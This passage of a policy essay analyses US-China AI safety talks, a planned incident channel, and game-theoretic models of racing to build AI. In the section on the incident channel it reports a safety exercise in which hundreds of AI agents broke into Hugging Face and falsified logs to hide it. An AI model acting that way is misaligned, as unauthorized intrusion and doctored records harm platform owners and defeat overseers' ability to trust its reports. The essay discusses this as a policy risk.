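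Both governments also held back. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they had not been part of the talks (ABP Live, *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Chinese state media, cited in NTV's *Trump ile Şi yeniden buluşacak* (2026), reported that Xi asked Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence openly. Neither government announced a concession on chips or Taiwan in return for the AI channel. China accepted the channel anyway, which counts against the idea that it always makes safety talks conditional on those two issues.

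### What the incident channel covers

Nobody outside the two governments knows exactly what the channel covers, and the governments may not have decided. The White House did not define "incident" when it announced the agreement. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

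Bessent told CNBC in September that he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and hackers who don't work for any government, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He had in mind a recent safety exercise in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible and said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

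The specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree somewhat about what should trigger an alert:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects alerts when an agent gains unauthorized access to computers in either country.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
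- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

The Hugging Face break-in would probably meet Triolo's threshold if the platform were Chinese, but it might not meet Chan's. A low threshold would produce many alerts and reveal a lot about each country's labs, while a high one might delay the first alert until after people had been hurt.

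Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Greer said that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to call. Both comments describe a lack of capacity and apply to the United States as well as China.

### November: the speech, Shenzhen and a missing meeting

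Bessent set out the American aims on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange testing methods and compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". But he said that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, and that neither should have illusions about their differences on AI.

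At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation to be the main theme of relations and quoted a saying that the future is bright but the road is winding, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). The two speeches were compatible, but only Bessent's contained proposals specific enough for the other side to accept or reject.

The following week the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from hostile countries. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, objected to closed "small circles" in AI, as 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026) reported. China did not cancel the summit or the AI talks in response.

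Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. They held hands and briefly hugged, but their disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that their understanding that humans should take part in military decisions does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. The two governments did agree to write an action plan for "strategic stability", the doctrine they had announced in May.

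It is unclear whether the next session of the SI Dialogue took place. Bessent said in September that it would happen in Shenzhen. On November 24, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as due that month. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as November 27 and said both governments had confirmed it. As of December 5, there appears to be no public account of a meeting on that day. Officials may have met quietly or postponed it. A short delay would be weak evidence of either government's intentions, but if several months passed without a meeting or an explanation, the promise of a regular dialogue would look much weaker.

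The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on December 14 and 15. The State Department announced on November 12 that Xi would come, but the Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm it, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). Trump later told Fox News that Xi was coming, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But on December 4 he said only that China would be represented in some form, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026).

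China's silence on such matters is a poor guide to what it will do. Its account of the November 12 call between the two foreign ministers left out a possible three-way meeting with Russia that the State Department had mentioned. A week later Xi took part in that meeting and signed a joint statement.

### China's conduct

The best evidence for intransigence is that China twice broke off talks meant to prevent accidents or reduce nuclear danger. A collision between warships would harm China too, so breaking off military talks in 2022 made China itself less safe. China cited Taiwan both times, and it restored the military talks after the San Francisco meeting. This is the stop-and-start pattern that linkage predicts. But breaking off talks did not change American policy on Taiwan, and a government that keeps using a failed tactic despite the harm to itself is at least close to intransigent.

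China has acted differently in 2026. The two militaries met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November to discuss encounters at sea and in the air, and in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Shanghai meeting began two days after Mao Ning's complaint about small circles. Chinese leaders still raised Taiwan at the summits but kept the talks going.

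China has refused to join nuclear disarmament negotiations with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller, according to La Opinión. This is weaker evidence of intransigence than it may seem, because a limit at current levels would leave China permanently behind, and a purely self-interested government could refuse it. That reasoning does not apply to talks about avoiding accidents, which would limit no one's arsenal, so the 2024 suspension is harder to defend. The three-way statement that Xi signed in Shenzhen covers reducing nuclear risk, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

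American critics also complained about whom China sent to Geneva. Yang Tao, who led the delegation, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania and was not an AI specialist. Sending a diplomat to a technical meeting can mean that a government wants to talk about politics, or that it has not decided which ministry is responsible. In 2026 China sent He Lifeng, a member of the Politburo, the Party's top group of about two dozen leaders. He Lifeng has far more authority than Yang but is not a technical expert either. The United States has no advantage in expertise, because a Treasury secretary leads its side.

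### American conduct

The United States has refused just as firmly. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Stan reports that his administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. The United States has made no counteroffer for a global body and seems unlikely to make one.

The administration has proposed an alternative to the forum it rejected, the alert channel that Bessent suggested. Its position therefore doesn't fit the last row of the table, despite the resemblance. A government that rejects one forum but makes an offer in another is choosing a form of cooperation. The same reasoning has to apply to China, which prefers the United Nations but joined the direct talks.

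Trump is also unwilling to slow American companies down or to share the country's lead with China. After the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. He had been a little more flexible that week, when he wrote that the government "will rein things in if we have to", according to The Independent News' *Trump-Xi talks go beyond trade* (2026). Xi has also resisted calls for a slowdown. If unwillingness to slow down showed intransigence, it would show it in both governments, but a more natural explanation is that each expects to gain from speed and neither has had a credible offer from the other to slow down together.

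Reversals are a more serious American problem. Trump dropped Biden's AI executive order and plan for promoting international AI norms. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer and later licensed a better chip, the H200. Chinese negotiators have good reason to ask how long an American promise will last. The problem is mostly an inability to commit, since no president can bind the next one without a treaty or a law. Even a willing partner would therefore prefer small, reversible steps.

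The US and Chinese militaries have been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, which the Chinese government disclosed after Xi's September visit. Disagreements within the US administration have slowed progress, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by The Korea Times. If China had caused the delay, some Americans would probably cite it as proof that China does not want to cooperate.

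### Do the talks serve delay or come first for a reason?

Skeptics can accept nearly all of this and still say that the talks commit the two countries to little. A CNN analysis, republished by Newsbomb as *Γιατί η σύνοδος κορυφής Τραμπ-Σι μπορεί να είναι περισσότερο θέαμα παρά ουσία*, suggested before the September summit that it might be more spectacle than substance. According to the analysis, a real agreement would limit AI development or let each country see into the other's industry. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the Beijing summit, likewise expected future meetings to manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts.

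A government can also use talks to gain time. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China could use friendly talks to discourage new American export controls while its companies close the gap. This strategy is plausible, but it has not worked very well so far, since American restrictions on chips caused new friction just before the Shenzhen summit. The talks have not slowed American AI companies either.

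Past practice supports a more favorable view. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their strategic weapons. Incident channels tend to come early because neither side has to give up a capability, agree on who is ahead, or admit an inspector. Officials on both sides also learn whom to call. McGuire thinks dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, though he suspects the September results are close to the most the relationship allows. Sisson expects no breakthrough soon but thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

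The history of US–China hotlines is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may be least willing to answer when it is embarrassed or angry. Triolo adds that the AI channel will last only if the two sides can protect the sensitive information shared through it.

How China uses the channel will be much better evidence of whether it is intransigent than its agreement to create it, and the same reasoning applies to the United States. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is intransigent. If an intransigent China would accept a proposal that requires so little of it 70 percent of the time, and a cooperative China 90 percent of the time, China's acceptance should lower the estimate only to about 44 percent.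 Suppose instead that there is a 5 percent chance that an intransigent China would use the channel to report an accident that American agencies had not detected, and a 30 percent chance that a cooperative China would. Such a report should lower the estimate from 50 percent to about 14 percent.

### The charge since April 2025

When Drexel's report appeared in April 2025, it was reasonable to accuse China of diplomatic intransigence. The only round of AI talks had been disappointing, and China had suspended its nuclear talks with the United States nine months earlier. Events since then count against the broad version of the charge, that China will not cooperate on AI at all. China accepted an American proposal within a week, raised the rank of its negotiator, and kept military talks going through disputes over chips and Taiwan.

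The narrower version, that China will not accept any agreement that requires a significant sacrifice, remains largely untested. No American administration is known to have offered China a specific, verifiable limit on AI that would also bind American companies, and China has not publicly offered the United States a comparable limit. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, but both this view and Drexel's premise are forecasts. Neither government is known to have refused a proposal on surveillance or genetics, so Drexel's low ratings in those areas depend on his reading of the two countries' values and interests.

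The channel could provide a modest test of intransigence without a new treaty. Each government could require its AI companies to report serious incidents, tell the other what reporting threshold it uses, and name the office to contact. None of this would slow a lab down or reveal how a model works. If one government took these steps and the other repeatedly declined to, without a counteroffer or a plausible reason, the charge of intransigence against the second would be much stronger than the charge against either is now.

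## Race to the bottom: what it is and when it happens

Drexel's third premise is that rivals who are nearly equal and do not cooperate will probably enter a race to the bottom. In such a race, each lowers its standards because the other may do so first, and both end up worse off in their own view. Suppose an American company and a Chinese one each spend twelve weeks checking whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The American company cuts its checks to eight weeks so that it can release first. The Chinese company responds by cutting to six, and within two years both do only a quick check. Neither has gained an advantage, and both now sell models they would rather have tested properly.

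A race like this needs three conditions:

- Lower standards bring a real advantage over the rival. If the checks took an afternoon, nobody would gain much by skipping them.
- Each side sees the other lower its standards, or fears that it will, and responds. Because fear is enough, a false rumor can start a race.
- Both sides would prefer that both kept the higher standard.

Two countries can be equally advanced in AI and on bad terms without meeting any of these conditions, so Drexel's premise needs separate support in each of the four domains.

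### Arms races, disagreements and one-sided declines

An arms race is a competition to have more or better weapons, and it need not lower anyone's standards. In 1962, while the United States was still expanding its nuclear arsenal, John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for its nuclear weapons in Europe to prevent unauthorized use.

Governments may also disagree about values. If Chinese leaders think the police should be able to identify everyone in a crowd, they are not lowering their own standards when they buy more cameras, and an American promise to restrain its own police would not change their minds.

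In a one-sided decline, one country lowers its standards and the other does not follow. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after Nixon gave up the American one, but the United States did not restart its own.

It can be hard to tell whether a government dropped a standard to compete with a rival or because it thought the standard was useless. Within days of revoking Biden's main AI order, Trump told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Revoking the order was a step in a race only if he thought Biden's requirements were useful but too burdensome while China was catching up. The test is whether a government would restore the standard if it were sure its rival would keep it too.

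### Delaware and California

The idea of a race to the bottom comes largely from American company law. A company can register in any state, no matter where it does business, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and its shareholders. The state collects a fee in return.

In the nineteenth century, most states limited how large a company could grow. New York capped a business corporation's capital at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890. New Jersey had looser rules and let companies own shares in other companies, so New York businesses began to register there. New York loosened its own law in 1890, 1892 and 1901, and during that period its governor approved a special charter to keep General Electric from going to New Jersey. Still, by 1904 the seven largest trusts in the country were all New Jersey companies. In his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, Supreme Court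 justice Louis Brandeis (1933) told this history and concluded that the big industrial states had dropped their limits because they thought it "futile to insist upon them", not because they had changed their minds. The history he described meets all three conditions.

New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, and Delaware took over as the favorite state for registering companies. It has depended on the business ever since. Registration fees supplied an average of 17 percent of its tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, according to *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014). In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, described the result as a "race for the bottom". He argued that managers choose where a company registers, so states write laws that suit managers at the expense of shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that bad rules would lower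 a company's share price and might lead to bankruptcy or a takeover, and its managers would then lose their jobs. Managers would therefore choose good rules, and states would compete to provide them.

Romano thinks the evidence favors Winter, because competition has mostly produced laws that investors want. But this does not answer Brandeis's concern about workers, small shopkeepers and democracy, because Romano assumes that company law significantly affects only managers and shareholders. The same competition can be a race to the top for shareholders and a race to the bottom for everyone else, so anyone who claims that AI standards are falling has to say whose interests those standards protect.

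Competition between states for incorporations has recently revived. In March 2025 a Texas lawmaker promised that a new bill would make his state the best place to incorporate. Brian Quinn, a law professor at Boston College, could think of no recent precedent for such open rivalry between states (Hals, *Delaware Aims to Remain Top Corporate Legal Home; Texas Marshals A Challenge*, 2025). Delaware responded with a law that limits shareholders' access to company records (Daily Journal, *Delaware fights to keep its corporate crown*, 2026). The state's supreme court upheld the law in February 2026, but companies have kept leaving, according to the law firm Foley. According to a forecast on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the market will split, with widely held companies staying in Delaware and companies with a controlling owner choosing Nevada or Texas. If that forecast is right, states will offer different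 rules to different kinds of companies instead of converging on the same minimal rules.

David Vogel described the opposite process in *Trading Up* (1995). Congress let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and later let other states copy them. Carmakers could not afford to give up the California market, and making two versions of every car was expensive. In 1990 Congress raised the national limits to roughly California's level. In Europe, German carmakers that already met strict American rules supported stricter European ones, which would be harder for their competitors to meet.

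The two cases differ mainly in what a company must do to escape the rule. A company could avoid New York's limits by registering in New Jersey and still do business in New York, while a carmaker could avoid California's limits only by not selling cars there. Rules that apply where a product is sold therefore tend to resist a race to the bottom better than rules that apply where a company registers or produces. This is encouraging for chatbots and medical software, because a Chinese company that wants customers in Europe has to meet European rules, but less so for weapons and secret research, which no foreign customer can insist on inspecting.

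### When standards fall

Races to the bottom seem to be less common than people often assume. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveys research on labor, the environment, corporate governance and banking. They write that a race requires companies to move across borders in response to regulation, and governments to set their rules with those moves in mind. The two rarely happen together. More often, local politics leads to different rules in different places. When rules become more alike, it is usually because governments copied each other or agreed to harmonize them.

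*The Race to the Middle*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, gives some reasons American states often settle on moderate rules. Companies like rules they already know, compatible rules make it easier to operate in several states, and mainstream rules are less likely to provoke federal intervention. The last reason does not apply to the United States and China, which have no government above them.

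The direction can also vary within one field. In *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism*, Fox (2000) found a modest race to the bottom in competition law, but also a race to the top and a contest between countries to provide the model for the rest of the world. A similar contest could easily happen in AI, since Washington and Beijing both want other countries to adopt their approach.

There is stronger evidence of a race in labor standards. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) compared 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that when labor standards fell in some countries, they tended to fall in others. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in the text of the law. If AI standards behave similarly, the first sign of a race would be shorter tests and fewer inspections while the written rules stayed the same.

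These studies are only a rough guide to the rivalry between the United States and China. AI labs can't easily move from San Francisco to Shenzhen, so competition for companies is probably weaker than it was between New York and New Jersey. But a government that fears military defeat may react much more strongly than one that fears losing a factory. Several researchers have built mathematical models of that kind of race.

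### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later researchers have built on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

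A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader plans a safety of 0.6, the laggard can win by setting its own safety just below 0.5, which is worth almost 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the laggard lowers its safety. The leader then lowers its own by just enough to get ahead again, and the process repeats until the leader's safety is down to 0.2. At that point, the laggard would have to go below 0.1 to win, which is worth less to it than the 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5) it gets by letting the leader win.

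The leader's safety is the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.1 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 0.9. With the same gap and *e* = 0.5, safety is 0.2 and the risk is 0.8. If *e* falls to 0.1, safety can reach 1 and the risk can fall to 0.

Enmity also affects whether the two teams would want an agreement. At *e* = 0.5, the laggard would get 0.5 if both teams took full precautions, but gets only 0.1 from the race. At *e* = 1, it gets nothing in either case, because it will lose and sees losing as no better than a disaster. Only the leader would benefit from mutual restraint, so the third condition for a race to the bottom does not hold.

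These figures are not forecasts, because the model measures capability relative to the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions, and nobody knows how large that advantage is for OpenAI or DeepSeek. A gap of 0.1 means a lead worth a tenth of that advantage. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, so the first condition is always met. In practice, some safety work improves the product. For example, companies are more likely to buy an AI agent that follows instructions.

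Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams at *e* = 1, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, the model gives a 50 percent risk of disaster. If both know both capabilities, the average risk is about 67 percent. The difference is larger at *e* = 0.5, where the same change in information raises the risk from zero to about 42 percent. More competitors also increase the danger. With five fully informed teams at *e* = 1, the average risk is about 83 percent.

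This model is a reason for some caution about the SI Dialogue, because exchanging testing methods could reveal how close the two countries are, which is harmful in this model. But the exchange could also help each government check how careful the other is, and such checks could support an agreement, which the basic model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race, along with joint projects and shared technology that would reduce enmity.

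### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Whether reassurance can stop a race depends on what each country would do if it were sure the other would hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, provides a simple model of this. In the model, two equal countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each either proceeds carefully or accelerates by neglecting risks, and exactly one gets AGI first.

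The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents the danger of misuse, war or losing control of AGI.

Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 25 percent. These values are invented. If only China accelerates, the United States has a 25 percent chance of getting 10 and a 75 percent chance of getting 2, so its expected payoff is 4 minus *c*. The tables give the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

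With a shared cost of 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **The United States accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

With a shared cost of 3, they face a trust dilemma:

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **The United States accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

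In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by accelerating, whether China accelerates or is careful. The same is true for China, so both accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were careful. Reassurance doesn't help, because even if the United States were certain that China would be careful, it would still accelerate to get 7 instead of 6.

In the trust dilemma, the United States wants to be careful if China is careful, and to accelerate only if China accelerates. There are then two stable outcomes, one in which both countries are careful and one in which both race. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game. *The Manhattan Trap* and *Against racing to AGI* both argue that the race to build the most powerful AI has this structure.

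The competitive gain from accelerating is (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), which is 2 in both tables. If this gain is larger than the shared cost, *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they face a trust dilemma. Under these payoffs, a country should be careful only if it thinks the probability that the other will be careful is greater than the gain divided by *c*. American leaders would need to be more than 67 percent sure that China will be careful if *c* is 3, but only more than 10 percent sure if *c* is 20.

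In a trust dilemma, an inspection or a record of kept promises can therefore stop a race by raising each side's confidence above the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma, stopping the race requires changing the payoffs, for example by sharing the benefits. If each country credibly promised to share so much that coming second was worth 7, the competitive gain would fall to 0.75. That is less than a shared cost of 1, so the first table would become a trust dilemma.

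Both countries in the model have the same beliefs, but the United States and China may not. Suppose that American leaders put the shared cost at 3 and Chinese leaders put it at 1. China would accelerate regardless of what the United States did, and the United States, expecting this, would accelerate too. A race can therefore start even if only one government doubts the danger and the other would have preferred to avoid racing.

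#### Repeated choices

Governments can also change course as they go. In a second version of the model, the two countries invest in repeated rounds until one develops AGI, earning smaller benefits from ordinary AI along the way. Restraint is easier to maintain if AGI seems far off, because the ordinary benefits then matter more.

This example uses the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above and assumes that each country picks one pace and sticks to it. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, mutual care is stable as long as it earns each country at least about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 1. Careful development might pay better if hospitals and banks bought only well-tested systems, much as California's drivers could buy only cleaner cars.

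Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. Abraham and colleagues point out that this threat works only if each can detect what the other is doing. Verification is therefore more useful when the game is repeated, even if a single round is a prisoner's dilemma.

#### Does a worse disaster deter a race?

In the RAND model, fear of a shared disaster can make restraint stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

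Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees for races already under way. If the rival will accelerate anyway, the danger exists whatever you do, so it should not affect your choice. The tables show the same effect: when China accelerates, the United States gets 2 more by accelerating than by being careful, whether the shared cost is 1 or 3. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race, and proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the winner's gains.

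This argument assumes that the rival's acceleration is already settled and that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. The first assumption might be true in the last weeks before a decisive system is ready, but American and Chinese leaders can still observe and respond to each other over months or years. Abraham and colleagues also make the second assumption, and list it among the limits of their model. If a second racer raised the shared cost by more than 2 in the tables, the United States would do better by being careful even while China accelerated.

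In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow the harm from a disaster to exceed the benefit of winning safely. A disaster can therefore be much worse than losing, even for bitter enemies, whereas in Armstrong's model the two are equally bad at *e* = 1. They distinguish a "preemption" world, in which racing is the only stable outcome, from a "trust" world, in which a mutual pause is also stable. States move toward the trust world if they think that losing control of superintelligence would do more harm, that winning would bring less benefit, or that nobody can be sure of building it. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters by researchers and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But in these models the outcome depends on what the two governments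 believe, and Trump and Xi have both resisted calls to slow down.

### What a lower standard would buy in the four domains

Two countries can face a prisoner's dilemma over one decision and a trust dilemma over another. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, uses nuclear weapons as an example. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because if only one country has them, it can take what it wants from the other. Using them against a country that can strike back is closer to a trust dilemma. For AI too, it makes more sense to ask about particular standards than about "the AI race". The most useful question is whether a country would gain an advantage over its rival by lowering a standard.

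In war and catastrophic risk, dropping a safeguard would plausibly give one side an advantage. An army that lets software strike without waiting for a person's approval may act faster than its enemy, if the software is reliable enough not to hit the wrong target. A lab that skips a month of safety tests may release its model a month earlier. Catastrophic risk fits the RAND model best, because an AI that escaped from a lab in either country could harm both.

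Domestic surveillance is harder to explain as a race to the bottom. Scanning every face in a Xinjiang market gives China no direct advantage over the United States, even if an American city requires a warrant for such scans. It may help China indirectly, since more images can improve face recognition software and a large home market helps companies sell abroad. A race to the bottom is therefore more likely in exports, where a seller that asks how the police will use its cameras may lose the contract to one that does not. Domestic surveillance probably fails the third condition as well, because a government that wants to watch its people does not see restraint by both countries as an improvement. If surveillance grows in both countries, it is more likely because each government wants it for its own reasons than because they are competing.

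Any national advantage from embryo editing would arrive only when the children grew up, about twenty years later, and nobody knows how to edit embryos reliably for a trait as complex as intelligence. Either government could still loosen its rules for fear that the other was about to. But a race like the one over company charters seems more likely in the near future. Patients can travel, and clinics can open wherever the law allows more, so a country might relax its rules to attract their business without considering its rivals' strength. Any country with good fertility clinics could join that race, so an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough to stop it.

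## Capability balance: whether parity or a lead lowers standards

In war and catastrophic risk, where dropping a safeguard could bring an advantage, a government's decision to keep it may depend on the capability balance, meaning how far the government is ahead of or behind its rival in the relevant AI capabilities. Drexel thinks near equality is dangerous and a large American lead would be safe. Formal models only partly support this view. In some of them the closest races are the most dangerous, while in others the danger peaks when one country is somewhat behind but can still hope to win.

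### What the balance could measure

News reports usually compare each country's best models. That comparison is reasonable for catastrophic risk, because a model's abilities largely determine whether it could escape control or help design a pathogen. For other kinds of competition, computing power, military adoption or how widely AI is used may matter more.

The United States is clearly ahead in computing power, which affects how soon a country can train its next model and how many copies it can run. In PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, Chris McGuire said American companies can make both better chips and far more of them. The experts PolitiFact interviewed thought China had the advantage in electricity and talent.

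Military adoption is harder to judge because both armies keep most of it secret. An army could also have the world's best model and use it badly. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies with many uses. Ding and Dafoe doubt that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, and they think an army's strength may depend more on how many drones it has than on how capable its software is.

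Diffusion is how widely people use a country's AI, at home and abroad. Chinese companies compete strongly on price. In US government tests in 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model in five of seven cases, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The American company Cursor built its own coding model on top of a Chinese one that anyone can download. Market share matters more than having the best model in determining whose rules foreign police forces follow when they buy surveillance software.

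### How large the American lead is

Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading China "very substantially", according to IANS's *US ‘very substantially’ leading China in AI*. Most outside estimates of the gap between the best public models are in months:

- In January 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told PolitiFact that a Chinese company typically matches a new American model after six to 18 months.
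- In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government agency, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder noted that the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, showed a roughly constant gap.
- In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the best downloadable Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
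- In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. It put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Other estimates compare test scores, and these vary much more. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent. But in late November the gap on Artificial Analysis's index was 28 percent, with the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scoring 47 and the best American one, Claude Fable 5.2, scoring 65.

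American models improved between October and November, but much of the difference probably comes from the tests. If a test is easy, every good model scores near the top and the gap looks small. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its index, which slightly lowered Chinese scores. Estimates of the gap in months are easier to interpret, but they also depend on the choice of models and leave out unreleased ones.

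The balance also changes quickly. Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same company, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the American lead "narrow and fragile".

American policy has some influence on the gap between American and Chinese models. The Commerce Department has tightened its rules on Asian data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models as a result. American labs have also made it harder to copy their models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months. A nine-month lead would still be far from the decisive superiority Drexel wants, unless AI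 starts to improve so fast that nine months is enough.

### A laggard that can still win

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that compete to be first to use a powerful but risky technology. Each learns more about the technology over time, partly by luck. In every period, each country can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A country can use the technology safely once it has fully mastered it, but any attempt before then might cause a disaster that harms both countries.

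A country gets 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −*e* if its rival wins, where *e* stands for enmity, as in Armstrong's model. Because *e* is always below 1 here, both countries would rather lose than have a disaster.

In one example, using the most powerful version a country can build carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, while using the version one step below it carries a 1 percent risk. A laggard one step behind has to take the 11 percent risk to compete. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at a 1 percent risk.

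Whether the laggard takes the larger risk depends on enmity and on how good its chances are:

- If enmity is low, both countries wait until the technology is safe.
- If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard holds back until it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous than an uneven one.
- If enmity is high and the laggard has a good chance, it takes the risk immediately. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up.

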